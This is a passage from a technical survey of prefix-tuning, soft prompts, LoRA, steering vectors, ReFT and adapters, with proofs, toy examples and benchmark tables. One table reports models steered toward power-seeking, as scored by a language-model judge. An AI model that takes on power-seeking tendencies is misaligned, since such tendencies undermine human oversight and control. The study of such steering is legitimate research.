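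The prefix thus adds the vector $\lambda(p - o)$ to the head's output. The vector's size depends on $\lambda$, which varies with the current token and the rest of the text. Its direction also varies, because different queries select different prefix values. A constant vector added at the same point would have the same size and direction for every token, although later layers could still make its effect vary.

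In the earlier two-token language, A and B should alternate 90% of the time. Suppose a single head outputs one number, B's logit, and A's logit is zero. The query is 1 after A and −1 after B. The text has four tokens whose keys and values are all zero, so $Z_x = 4$, the output is 0, and B's probability is 50%.

Now add one prefix token with a key of 3. After A its score is 3, which gives $Z_P = e^3 \approx 20.1$ and *λ* = 0.83. After B the score is −3, and *λ* is only 0.01. This token has a strong effect in one context and almost none in the other. A second prefix token with a key of −3 does the reverse. If their values are +2.65 and −2.65, the head meets both targets:

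| Previous token | Length of text | *λ* | Shift in log-odds of B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 tokens | 0.83 | +2.2 | 90% |
| B | 4 tokens | 0.83 | −2.2 | 10% |
| A | 100 tokens | 0.17 | +0.44 | 61% |
| B | 100 tokens | 0.17 | −0.44 | 39% |

The last two rows show that the prefix weakens as the text grows, because each further text token adds to $Z_x$ and so reduces the prefix's share of the attention. Raising the keys to 6 and −6 would keep *λ* at 0.80 for 100 tokens, but *λ* would be 0.99 for four tokens. The text's own output is multiplied by 1 − *λ*, so a short text would then contribute almost nothing to a real head's output.

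*How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?* (2026) reports that the developers of Prefix-Tuning+, a 2025 method, identified this trade-off between the weight of the prefix and fidelity to the input. They moved the prefix out of the attention head into a separate trained matrix.

The weight *λ* can never be exactly zero either. Adding a vector of zeros has no effect, but *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* proves that no prefix leaves a standard attention head unchanged on every input, so the only way to switch a prefix off completely is to remove it. The paper also proves that a typical prefix cannot be merged into the head's weights, because when the text is a single token, a standard head computes a linear function of that token plus a constant, and a head with a prefix generally does not.

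### ReasonCACHE

Gupta and colleagues asked whether prefixes could teach a model to solve multi-step problems. Their method, ReasonCACHE, is ordinary prefix-tuning on worked solutions with the likelihood loss.

They trained prefixes for Llama 2 on about 400,000 mathematics problems and tested them on GSM8K and MATH. For harder questions, they used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and a collection of long solutions, excluding any longer than 4,096 tokens. They tested this model on AIME, a competition for strong school students, and on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA.

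On GPQA-Diamond, the prefix reached 41.92%, ahead of LoRA and full fine-tuning. Gupta and colleagues report a lead of about 11% over full fine-tuning. If that figure is relative, the lead is about four percentage points, or eight questions. The 95% interval around the prefix's score extends about seven points either way, so a lead of that size could easily be due to chance. The prefix's answers were 34% shorter than the fully fine-tuned model's. LoRA's answers were even shorter, but less accurate.

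None of the methods improved on the original model's AIME score of about 13%. The prefix left the score unchanged, and training the weights lowered it to about 10%. Gupta and colleagues suspect that removing the longest solutions took out the kind of reasoning that competition problems need.

On GSM8K, the prefix beat the best prompt with worked examples by 44.8 points. It needed 59% less training data and 46% fewer stored parameters than LoRA to reach 50% accuracy. With plenty of data, full fine-tuning was still more accurate.

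Two details weaken the comparison with LoRA. The parameter count leaves out the helper network that generates the prefix during training, although training without that network lowered accuracy at every prefix size. Every method in this experiment also used the same learning rate, 0.00002, whereas Gupta and colleagues trained LoRA at a rate fifty times higher for the Qwen model. LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so it may have learned too slowly on GSM8K.

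### In what sense can a prefix express more than LoRA?

Gupta and colleagues also prove that, for one attention layer and one fixed text, a prefix can be strictly more expressive than LoRA. The layer's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so it can only point in directions that some combination of those vectors covers. They compare the methods by how many new directions each can add.

LoRA changes the value matrix, and this change affects the output only through the text's hidden states. If *t* of these states are linearly independent and the update has rank *r*, LoRA adds at most min(*t*, *r*) directions. A prefix of *m* tokens can add as many as *m* directions, whatever the text contains. As long as the space has room for more directions, the method with the higher limit can reach more of them.

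Their example uses a text whose hidden states are all multiples of one vector. The attention head should output one direction for positive multiples and a perpendicular direction for negative ones. LoRA fails at every rank because all the values still lie on a single line after any change to the value matrix. Two prefix tokens are enough if each holds one of the desired outputs as its value and their keys point in opposite directions. The error approaches zero as the keys get longer.

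A real passage of several hundred different tokens usually has many independent hidden states, so the comparison is between the prefix length *m* and the LoRA rank *r*. For a square value matrix with *d* rows, a rank-*r* update trains 2*dr* numbers and a prefix of *m* tokens trains 2*dm* numbers in that layer. With equal budgets, *m* equals *r*, and the theorem gives neither method an advantage. It also doesn't cover LoRA's effects outside the value matrix, such as changing which text tokens attend to each other.

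Measurements inside Llama 2 support the theory less than they seem to. In most heads, the original model's values mainly occupy fewer than half of the available dimensions. Gupta and colleagues found that typically 70% to 90% of the learned prefix values' length lay outside those dimensions, and they conclude that the prefix uses directions the original model made little use of. But random vectors would also score about 71% or more on this measure. The final hidden states provide better evidence, since those of the model with a prefix spread over about 20% more dimensions than those of the fine-tuned models, though this does not show that the spread causes the higher accuracy.

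### Program-as-Weights

A second comparison from 2026 favours LoRA. In *Program-as-Weights*, Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026) wanted to turn a written task description, such as "classify if this is urgent", into a small file that adapts a frozen 0.6-billion-parameter model. A larger network, the compiler, reads the description and outputs either a prefix of 64 tokens for every layer or a LoRA update. The small model also receives a cleaned-up description with a few examples.

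They trained both versions with the same amount of computation and tested them on descriptions the compiler had not seen. The score is the percentage of outputs that exactly match the reference.

| Method | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Written prompt only | 9.8% |
| Generated prefix | 50.4% |
| Generated LoRA, rank 18 (same size as the prefix) | 56.5% |
| Generated LoRA, rank 64 | 65.7% |

Gupta and colleagues optimised a prefix for each task, but Zhang and colleagues' compiler has to produce a good one in a single pass. The compiler's results therefore depend partly on how easily a network can learn to generate each kind of adaptation. When Zhang and colleagues tried more flexible ways of generating the LoRA update, accuracy fell from 62.2% to as low as 55.6%. Generating a prefix and a LoRA update together gave 60.3%, also below LoRA alone.

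When Zhang and colleagues replaced the compiler with one that reads images, LoRA beat the prefix on five of six tasks. The exception was converting pictures of formulas into LaTeX code, where the prefix scored 39.1% and LoRA 18.1%. They attribute LoRA's low score to the long examples in the written description, which left the small model too little room in its context.

The two studies differ in models, tasks and training, so neither shows which method is better in general. *Program-as-Weights* matches size and computation more carefully, while ReasonCACHE tests prefixes in the usual way, training them separately for each task.

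### Soft prompts trained by reinforcement learning

In ReasonCACHE's tests, soft prompts brought only modest gains. Xu, Chen and Chen trained them differently in *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026), by sampling answers to mathematics problems and rewarding the correct ones. They call the trained vectors prefixes, but the vectors enter only at the input, so they are soft prompts. Their method, IMAX, trains two soft prompts for each model and adds a small reward when a classifier can identify which one produced an answer.

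The table shows results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Each model answered every problem four times, and in the soft-prompt runs it used each of the two prompts twice per problem.

| Model and measure | Untrained | Soft prompts, correctness reward only | Soft prompts, IMAX | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: average accuracy | 30.0% | 43.5% | 50.5% | 59.8% |
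| Qwen3-4B: at least one correct answer | 52.0% | 57.6% | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-8B: average accuracy | 33.7% | 40.2% | 41.0% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-8B: at least one correct answer | 58.6% | 66.4% | 67.2% | 74.2% |

Training all the weights gave clearly higher average accuracy. The soft prompts came closer when only one of four answers had to be correct, probably in part because two different prompts lead to more varied attempts. IMAX's average accuracy was 5 points below full training for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 9 points below for the 4B model and 24 points below for the 8B model. Lester and colleagues found the opposite trend on language-understanding tasks, where soft prompts caught up as models grew. Three models from two generations are too few to establish a trend, but the result is a reason not to assume that scale will close the gap for reasoning.

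### What no prefix can change within a layer

The attention formula also shows a limit. If a text token had the attention weight $a_j$ before, its weight with the prefix is $(1-\lambda)a_j$. Every text token's weight shrinks by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same:

$$\frac{a'_j}{a'_k} = \frac{(1-\lambda)\,a_j}{(1-\lambda)\,a_k} = \frac{a_j}{a_k}$$

A prefix can add a bias to an attention layer's output but cannot change how a head divides its attention within the text. If a head gives the first word of a question twice as much attention as the last, it will still do so with any prefix in that layer. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) use this fact in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* to prove that soft prompts and prefixes are strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning. LoRA can change the division by altering the query or key matrix. A constant vector added to the hidden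 states before the layer can also change it, so an added vector is not simply a weaker kind of prefix.

The limit applies to one layer at a time. A prefix in layer 1 changes the hidden states that reach layer 2, which changes the queries and keys computed there. In a deep model, attention among the text's tokens can therefore change in every layer except the first.

A small example shows what the limit rules out. Suppose two texts end with the same token, "A ?" and "B ?". At the question mark, a head outputs (1, 0) for the first text and (0, 1) for the second. The new task needs these outputs swapped. The question mark has the same query in both texts, so the prefix average *p* is also the same, and only *λ* can differ. The two targets require

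$$(1-\lambda_1)\,(1,0) + \lambda_1\, p = (0,1), \qquad (1-\lambda_2)\,(0,1) + \lambda_2\, p = (1,0)$$

The first equation makes the first coordinate of *p* negative, and the second makes it positive. No prefix of any length satisfies both. A rank-one change to the weights is enough, because adding the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

to the identity swaps the two coordinates. This is a task that LoRA can do at the lowest possible rank and that a prefix in the same layer cannot do at all, the reverse of Gupta and colleagues' example.

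*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* builds its datasets on the same principle. For a given one-layer transformer, it constructs two examples that share their last token but need different outputs at that token. The feed-forward block might correct the output afterwards, so the proof assumes that only a few inputs to this block can lead to each desired output. This is true if the block's weights are small enough.

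The researchers checked this with vectors of ten numbers and three such datasets. Beyond a certain length, longer soft prompts did not reduce the error. Training either the feed-forward block or a rank-2 LoRA update reduced it almost to zero.

The same work proves that some sets of *n* examples require at least *n* soft-prompt vectors, and that LoRA can fit *n* examples with a number of parameters proportional to *nd*. Since *n* vectors of dimension *d* also contain *nd* numbers, these two results alone don't show that LoRA needs fewer parameters.

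The evidence is weaker for models with many layers. If no attention or feed-forward block changes its output enough to merge two inputs, different inputs always lead to different final vectors, so a task that needs identical vectors for two inputs is impossible. This condition holds only for soft prompts of limited size, and in training experiments with LLaMA 7B, the soft prompts kept growing until the loss levelled off. Most tasks also don't need identical vectors, because two different final vectors can still give the same most likely token.

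### How a prompt can nevertheless express any function

Other theorems seem to contradict these limits. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* itself proves that, for any required precision, there is one transformer that can approximate every function that doesn't change too abruptly, using a different soft prompt for each function.

The proof divides the possible inputs and outputs into a grid, which leaves a finite number of functions. It numbers these functions and builds a transformer that contains all of them, so the soft prompt only selects which one to use. This transformer has to be enormous. For inputs of two tokens with one coordinate each, and ten steps per coordinate, there are 100 possible inputs and 100 possible outputs, which gives $100^{100}$ functions.

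*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) showed that much smaller models are enough. A prefix on a single attention head can approximate any continuous function, and the paper gives bounds on the prefix length needed for a given precision.

This is compatible with their own earlier limit because the prefix can do the work without using attention within the text. If *λ* is close to 1, the head's output is almost equal to the prefix average *p*:

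$$p(q) = \frac{\sum_i e^{q\cdot k_i}\, v_i}{\sum_i e^{q\cdot k_i}}$$

(The constant $\sqrt{d_h}$ is left out here.) When all the keys have the same length, the key closest to *q* gets the largest weight. The prefix then works as a lookup table. It can make the head compute a function *f* if its keys are spread throughout the space of queries and each key is paired with the value of *f* at that point. In statistics, this way of estimating a function from nearby points is called the Nadaraya–Watson estimator.

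The table can represent any continuous function of the current token's query, but it cannot solve the swapping task because the lookup returns the same entry for both texts.

In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) use this estimator to show that the network needs no training. They solve a system of linear equations to find a soft prompt that makes one attention layer with random weights imitate the estimator. With the right prompt, the layer can approximate any function that meets a mild smoothness condition.

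The table grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Covering a space with ten points in each direction takes 100 prompt tokens for two dimensions and 100,000 for five. Hsu and Lai's error rates depend on the number of dimensions the data occupies, which may be much smaller than the length of the vectors. They also find trade-offs between the prompt's length, the size of its vectors and the width of the network.

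Such prefixes may still be hard to train. The 2025 survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* notes that Petrov and colleagues' proof includes no optimisation or experiments, so it does not show that training would find the prefixes it describes.

### Prompting a predictor of coin flips

The theorems so far depend on the network's structure. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) ask how the training data limits what a prompt can do.

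A small transformer was trained on sequences of 100 coin flips. Each sequence came from a different coin, whose probability of heads was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The best way to predict the next flip is Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *n* flips with *k* heads.

Genewein and colleagues then tried to adapt the frozen model to a single coin that shows heads 20% of the time, so the ideal prediction is always 20%. A prompt of real flips works like extra evidence. With six flips, the model's first prediction can be 12.5% (no heads) or 25% (one head), but not 20%, and later flips keep changing it. An exhaustive search confirmed that no sequence of six flips was optimal. A soft prompt of six trained vectors was optimal, and it also worked well for sequences four times as long as those used to train it.

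The second target was an equal mixture of two coins, one with 20% heads and one with 80%, and each sequence came from only one of them. A good predictor has to work out which coin it is seeing and then keep using that coin's probability.

| Flips so far | Laplace's rule | Best prediction for the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 7 heads, 3 tails | 67% | 80% |
| 10 heads | 92% | 80% |

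No sequence of real flips can turn the first strategy into the second. A prompt with *h* heads and *t* tails changes Laplace's rule to (*k* + *h* + 1)/(*n* + *h* + *t* + 2). A long, balanced prompt keeps predictions near 50% for longer, and an unbalanced one pulls them to one side, but neither makes the model choose between 20% and 80%. In Bayesian terms, the model starts with a flat distribution over possible coins. Flips can only give it a single peak, and the mixture needs two.

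That argument covers prompts of real tokens given to an ideal predictor. It might not apply to a soft prompt, which could produce internal states that no sequence of flips can. In the experiments, soft prompts improved predictions for the mixture but did not reach the optimum in ten training runs, and lengthening them from 6 to 25 vectors did not help. LoRA and full fine-tuning both reached it. The experiments used one small model, so they don't prove that soft prompts in general cannot reach the optimum.

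The transformer had only one layer, so its soft prompts were close to learned prefixes. They were slightly more restricted, because the same vector had to supply both the key and the value.

Genewein and colleagues repeated the test with an untrained transformer that had random weights. Soft prompts brought its predictions surprisingly close to the best ones for the mixture, which fits Hsu and Lai's later theorem. But the predictions became much worse after 50 flips, the length of the sequences used to train the prompts. The soft prompt seems to have produced a solution for short sequences instead of using a general ability.

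The limit also depends on which coins the model saw in training. If it had seen only those two coins, or no coins near 50%, a balanced prompt could have kept two peaks in the distribution. Nobody can write down the distribution of tasks in a large language model's training data, so it is hard to tell in advance whether a new task resembles the single coin or the mixture.

### How the theorems fit together

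The results differ in what they hold fixed and in the order in which the model, the task and the prompt are chosen.

| Source | Fixed | Free to vary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and colleagues, 2023 | Any attention layer and its input | The prefix | Attention ratios within the text stay the same |
| *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, limit | A one-layer model, then two examples chosen to defeat it | A prompt of any length | No prompt fits both examples |
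| The same work, universality | The required precision | The model, built once for all functions; then a prompt for each | A prompt exists for every function |
| Petrov and colleagues, 2024 | One attention head | Length and content of the prefix | Any continuous function |
| Hsu and Lai | Random weights in one layer | Width of the layer; length and size of the prompt | Any sufficiently smooth function |
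| Genewein and colleagues | An ideal predictor for known training data | A prompt of real tokens | Some mixtures of known tasks are out of reach |

*Ask, and it shall be given* proves that there is a single transformer of finite size that can compute any computable function if it receives the right written prompt. The result holds for a transformer chosen for the proof and does not imply that GPT-2 or Llama has the same property. It is therefore compatible with a theorem that, for a particular model, there is a task no prompt can achieve.

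Someone who adapts an existing model cannot choose its weights, so the universality theorems give little guidance about whether a particular prefix will work. The proofs of failure fit this situation better, but the strongest of them apply only to a single layer. For a model with dozens of layers, no theorem in the table shows which tasks a prefix of practical length can learn and which need new weights.

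## When does adding a vector do the same as changing the weights?

Adding the same vector to a layer's output at every token is equivalent to changing the layer's bias. Adding it at only a few prompt tokens, as Bao and colleagues do, does not match any fixed bias, because a bias applies at every token. Many current models, including Llama, have no biases in the layers that write to the residual stream, so in these models the vector is a new parameter that fine-tuning the existing matrices would not train.

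Fine-tuning the layer's matrix *W* adds $\delta W x$ instead, which changes with the input *x*. Most methods between these two extremes add something that depends on the input in a limited way.

### From a constant vector to a full matrix

In this table, *x* is the input to a weight matrix and *h* is the hidden state that the method edits. The counts assume that each contains 4,096 numbers.

| Method | What it adds | Trained numbers at one place |
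|---|---|---|
| Constant vector | $v$ | 4,096 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | $u\,(k \cdot x)$ | 8,192 |
| DiReFT, rank 4 | $W_2^\top (W_1 h + b)$ | 32,772 |
| LoReFT, rank 4 | $R^\top (W h + b - R h)$ | 32,772 |
| Bottleneck adapter, rank 8 | $W_2\, \phi(W_1 h)$ | 65,536 |
| Full fine-tuning of one matrix and its bias | $\delta W x + \delta b$ | 16.8 million |

A rank-one LoRA update always adds a multiple of the same direction *u*, and the input determines the multiple's size and sign. LoReFT and DiReFT are two versions of ReFT. A bottleneck adapter reduces the hidden state to a few numbers, may apply a nonlinear function *φ*, and expands the result back to the original size.

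Suppose *W* is the identity matrix, so the layer normally passes its input through unchanged. The rank-one update below has *u* = (0, 1) and *k* = (1, 0).

| Edit | Output for input (2, 1) | Output for input (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Constant vector (0, 2) | (2, 3) | (−1, 5) |
| Rank-one update | (2, 3) | (−1, 2) |
| LoReFT, setting the second coordinate to 2 | (2, 2) | (−1, 2) |

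The constant vector and the rank-one update have the same effect on the first input. On the second input, the vector raises the second coordinate by 2, while the update lowers it by 1.

A method lower in the first table cannot always do everything a method above it can. For example, a LoRA update without a bias adds nothing when *x* is zero, so it cannot replace a constant vector on every input. It can come close if all real inputs share some component, because training can then find a *k* that makes $k \cdot x$ about 1 for all of them.

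For some goals, it seems to matter little whether the change depends on the input. *Why Steering Works* compares a constant vector, LoRA and a change to a whole feed-forward matrix, each applied at a single layer and trained with the same likelihood loss. A language model judge rated power-seeking on a scale from 0 to 4, and AxBench scores run from 0 to 2.

| Trained form | Power-seeking, Gemma-2-9B | Power-seeking, Qwen-2.5-7B | AxBench, Gemma-2-9B | AxBench, Qwen-2.5-7B |
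|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.87 | 2.24 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Extracted vector | 2.95 | 3.17 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Trained vector | 3.30 | 3.58 | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| LoRA | 3.41 | 3.05 | 1.52 | 1.32 |
| Whole matrix and bias | 3.50 | 3.53 | 1.45 | 1.13 |

The trained vector roughly matched the other forms on Gemma and scored higher on the AxBench test with Qwen. Training the matrix and bias together could have found the same solution by leaving the matrix unchanged, so its lower score on Qwen is due to training rather than a limit on what it can express. The AxBench test covered only ten concepts. For goals like these, pushing every hidden state in the same direction may be most of what is needed.

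### ReFT

*ReFT* (2024) adapts a technique from interpretability research. To test whether a few directions in the hidden state encode a concept, researchers run a model on two inputs, *b* and *s*, and replace the part of *b*'s hidden state that lies along those directions with the corresponding part from *s*:

$$b + R^\top (R s - R b)$$

The rows of *R* are perpendicular directions of length 1. If the output changes as it would for a different value of the concept, the directions probably encode that concept.

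LoReFT keeps this formula but has no second input, so it replaces *Rs* with trained values $Wh + b$, where *b* is now a trained bias. LoReFT can set a coordinate to a chosen value whatever it was before, whereas an added vector shifts it by a fixed amount. DiReFT, which amounts to LoRA applied directly to the hidden state, drops the subtraction and the requirement that the directions be perpendicular. This makes training faster and the results slightly worse.

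Developers train both versions with the likelihood loss. They choose which layers to edit and apply the edit at a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, so the extra computation does not grow with the prompt's length. *ReFT* reports that LoReFT used 15 to 65 times fewer trained parameters than LoRA and gave the best results on commonsense questions, instruction following and language understanding. The experiments also covered arithmetic, but the paper does not claim the best results there.

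### Vectors for selected attention heads

Each attention layer contains many heads that work in parallel. Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, trained vectors for only a few of them. Their method has two steps:

1. Train a scaling factor for every number that each head outputs, with a penalty that pushes most factors towards no change. Keep the heads with the largest changes and discard the factors.
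2. Train one constant vector for each remaining head.

With 3% of the heads in Llama 2-7B, the final model has 32 vectors of 128 numbers each, or 4,096 numbers in total. Yin and colleagues trained on 134 to 326 examples per task. The table gives percent accuracy on TruthfulQA, on questions that follow from a made-up fact in the prompt (MQuAKE), and on puzzles about family relationships (CLUTRR).

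| Method, Llama 2-7B | TruthfulQA | MQuAKE | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 28.4 | 18.9 | 64.7 |
| Extracted vectors for heads | 33.4 | 34.5 | 68.2 |
| Extracted vector for one layer | 46.8 | 37.9 | 66.2 |
| LoFiT | 58.1 | 73.4 | 89.7 |

In LoFiT, training the vectors mattered more than choosing the attention heads, although Yin and colleagues emphasise the choice of heads. When they trained vectors for randomly chosen heads, average accuracy across three models fell only from 73.4% to 69.4%. LoFiT performed about as well as LoRA across seven tasks while training 20 to 200 times fewer parameters.

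Although the method operates on heads, it can express no more than a constant vector per layer. The outputs of all heads pass through one matrix before they reach the residual stream. If $W_O^{(i)}$ is the part of that matrix that belongs to head *i*, the vectors $v_i$ add

$$\sum_i W_O^{(i)} v_i$$

to the residual stream, and this sum is the same for every token.

JoLA, the method in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (2025), learns which attention heads to edit while it trains the edits. It can rescale each head's output and add a vector to it. A trained gate controls each kind of edit, and training encourages gates to close completely where an edit is unnecessary. JoLA's edit depends on the input because rescaling changes a large head output more than a small one.

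### A steered and a fine-tuned feed-forward block

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, by Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), compares steering and fine-tuning mathematically to work out where steering should take place. The comparison starts with the gated feed-forward block of models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen:

$$\text{GLU}(h) = W_d\, m, \qquad m = \phi(W_g h) \odot (W_u h)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The block computes two vectors, uses one to scale the other, and maps the result *m* back to the residual stream.

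Suppose a developer adds a small vector Δ*h* to the input. Ignoring terms that involve products of small changes, the output changes by

$$W_d \left[\, g \odot (W_g\, \Delta h) + \phi(W_g h) \odot (W_u\, \Delta h) \,\right], \qquad g = \phi'(W_g h) \odot (W_u h)$$

If the developer instead makes small changes to all three matrices, the output changes by

$$(\Delta W_d)\, m + W_d \left[\, g \odot (\Delta W_g\, h) + \phi(W_g h) \odot (\Delta W_u\, h) \,\right]$$

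The brackets have the same form, but steering the input has no counterpart to $(\Delta W_d)\,m$. For example, if $W_d$ is the column (1, 0), the block can write only to the first coordinate of the residual stream, whatever its input. Changing $W_d$ to (1, 0.5) lets it write to the second coordinate too. Steering after the block can also change the second coordinate, because it can add any vector to the block's output.

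To match the changes inside the brackets exactly, a single Δ*h* would have to satisfy both $W_g \Delta h = \Delta W_g h$ and $W_u \Delta h = \Delta W_u h$. In Llama-3.1-8B, that is 28,672 equations in 4,096 unknowns. These equations need not all hold, because different changes inside the brackets can produce the same final output. But the required Δ*h* would generally differ from token to token, so a constant vector could not supply it. The analysis therefore helps in choosing where to steer, but it does not prove that steering can copy every fine-tuned block.

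### Steering after the skip connection

The skip connection carries the hidden state around the feed-forward block, and the model then adds the block's output to it. Adila and colleagues steer after this addition, where the hidden state contains the feed-forward output, the attention output and everything from earlier layers.

A constant vector has the same effect whether the developer adds it to the feed-forward block's output or to the full hidden state just after that output is added in. The choice matters when the edit is a function of its input, because the function can use only the information available at that point. In the extreme case where the feed-forward block always outputs zero, a function of that output is constant, while a function of the full hidden state can still vary with the text.

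Adila and colleagues also found that the feed-forward output in a fine-tuned Llama model was 40% to 70% of the size of the full output, depending on the layer. They take this as a sign that steering the feed-forward output alone would miss much of what fine-tuning changes. The evidence is indirect, because they measured the size of the outputs rather than how much fine-tuning changed them.

They then ask how well a linear edit after the skip connection can imitate a linear edit before it. The smallest possible relative error is

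$$\sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}\, \sin^2 \theta_i$$

Here the edit to be imitated is split into components. The fraction is each component's share of the edit's total size, and the angle $\theta_i$ measures how far that component's pattern across tokens lies from the patterns available in the full hidden state. If all the angles are zero, the imitation is exact.

Despite this result, the later position is not always better. A linear edit *A* to the feed-forward output adds $A W_d m$, which is the same change as adding $A W_d$ to $W_d$. This edit can change the feed-forward contribution without altering the rest of the hidden state. A linear edit after the skip connection acts on the sum of the two, so it cannot treat them separately.

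### Functions that need both methods

Adila and colleagues illustrate this difference with a two-dimensional example. The input is a number *x*, *F(x)* = ReLU(*x*), and the base model outputs $(x + F(x),\; 0)$, where the *x* term comes from the skip connection.

- Fine-tuning the output weights of *F* gives $(x + \alpha_1 F(x),\; \alpha_2 F(x))$. The *x* term stays fixed.
- Linear steering after the skip connection gives $(\beta_1 (x + F(x)),\; \beta_2 (x + F(x)))$. The two terms stay tied together.
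- Using both allows any combination of *x* and *F(x)* in the first coordinate.

The first coordinate alone shows the consequences. The base model outputs −1 at *x* = −1 and 2 at *x* = 1.

| Target function | Output at −1 | Output at 1 | Fine-tuning | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | −1 | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Twice the base output | −2 | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Absolute value of *x* | 1 | 1 | No | No | Yes |

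To produce the absolute value, fine-tuning changes the weight of *F* from 1 to −2, which gives *x* − 2 ReLU(*x*). Steering then multiplies the result by −1.

The example restricts fine-tuning to the output weights of one block, but full fine-tuning can also change *F* itself and every later layer. If steering multiplies the hidden state by an invertible matrix *M*, and we ignore normalisation, changing the later weights can have the same effect. Each later matrix $W_r$ that reads from the residual stream, including the output embeddings, becomes $W_r M$, and each later matrix $W_w$ that writes to it becomes $M^{-1} W_w$. Without steering, the modified model then gives the same output as the steered original. So steering and fine-tuning complement each other within a block, but the example does not show that steering can do something that fine-tuning the whole model cannot.

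*WAQS* (2026) similarly merges its steering function into the weights in practice. This is possible because the function multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and adds a constant, and its effect still depends on the input after the merge.

### How close did steering come to full fine-tuning?

The main method of Adila and colleagues places a bottleneck adapter after the skip connection in every layer. Each adapter has two trained matrices. At rank 8, the adapters for Llama-3.1-8B have about 2.1 million parameters in total, compared with 131,072 for one vector per layer.

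They tested the adapter on three sets of commonsense or reading questions (BoolQ, Winogrande and ARC-Challenge), two sets of math problems (GSM8K and AQuA), and ListOps, in which the model evaluates long nested expressions. The table shows the average difference in accuracy from full fine-tuning, in percentage points. All three methods use rank 8.

| Method | Share of model size | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3-4B |
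|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter after the skip connection | 0.04% | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| LoRA | 0.41–0.45% | −2.2 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
| ReFT | 0.04% | −6.5 | −10.9 | −4.7 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, where the adapter's share is even smaller, the adapter beat full fine-tuning by 0.7 points on BoolQ, 0.8 on Winogrande and 1.9 on ListOps, but trailed it by 0.6 on GSM8K.

LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on Qwen, so full fine-tuning is not an upper limit in this comparison. Its scores also come from a single run, while the others are averages of five. Some of the small gaps mean little. On Winogrande, where guessing gives 50%, full fine-tuning brought Gemma to only 51.4%, so a method that learned nothing would have come close.

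LoRA's deficit on the small models comes largely from ListOps. On Gemma it lost 12.2 points there, but the standard deviation between runs was 9.3 points, which suggests that some runs failed.

The comparison with ReFT does not show that the position after the skip connection caused the improvement. Adila and colleagues applied both ReFT and their adapter to the residual stream in every layer, but they applied ReFT only to the last prompt token or to a few tokens at each end of the prompt. ReFT also has constraints that their adapter lacks. They acknowledge that their results do not separate the effect of where the edit is made from the effect of how it is made.

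### One constant vector per layer

Adila and colleagues also replaced the matrices with one trained vector per layer, which is between 0.001% and 0.003% of the model's size. These are the differences from full fine-tuning, calculated from the accuracies they report:

| Task | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | −2.1 | −9.1 | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| Winogrande | −0.6 | 0.0 | −4.0 | +0.2 |
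| ARC-Challenge | −2.3 | −3.7 | −2.1 | −0.6 |
| GSM8K | −3.6 | −5.4 | +0.1 | −4.3 |
| AQuA | −5.3 | −5.9 | −1.4 | −2.8 |
| ListOps | −1.6 | −3.9 | −11.8 | −0.8 |
| Average | −2.6 | −4.7 | −3.4 | −1.4 |

(The paper gives −1.7 as the average for Llama-3.1-8B, but this includes a ListOps difference of −2.8 that does not match the listed accuracies.)

The vectors did best on the 8B model's commonsense and reading questions, where they matched full fine-tuning. They usually lost several points on mathematics. The largest loss was on ListOps with Qwen, where accuracy was 65.3%, compared with 77.1% for full fine-tuning. A rank-8 adapter lost only 3.1 points on the same task, but a rank-1 adapter lost 13.5, so the task seems to require an edit with several dimensions in Qwen. A rank-1 adapter was enough for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 68.5% on ListOps, slightly above full fine-tuning.

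Adila and colleagues state that their smallest versions have the best average on every model. But on Qwen, LoFiT was slightly ahead, with an average difference of −2.3, compared with −2.4 for the rank-1 adapter and −3.4 for the constant vectors.

On Llama-3.1-8B, LoFiT and JoLA trailed full fine-tuning by about 9 points on average, mostly because of Winogrande. LoFiT scored 48.7% on this task, about the same as guessing, while the constant vectors scored 86.6%. Limited expressiveness is unlikely to explain LoFiT's score, because in this test it edited every head, which also amounts to adding one constant vector per layer, but after attention instead of after the feed-forward block. It is more likely that the training failed. Editing every head also skips the head selection step that Yin and colleagues found helpful.

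### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

For a more open-ended test, Adila and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 52,000 instructions with answers. They then had a language model compare Llama's responses to 805 new instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's, correcting for response length.

| Method | Share of model size | Win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 11.5% | 0.5 |
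| Nonlinear adapter, rank 16 | 0.05% | 11.3% | 0.5 |
| Linear adapter, rank 16 | 0.05% | 11.0% | 0.5 |
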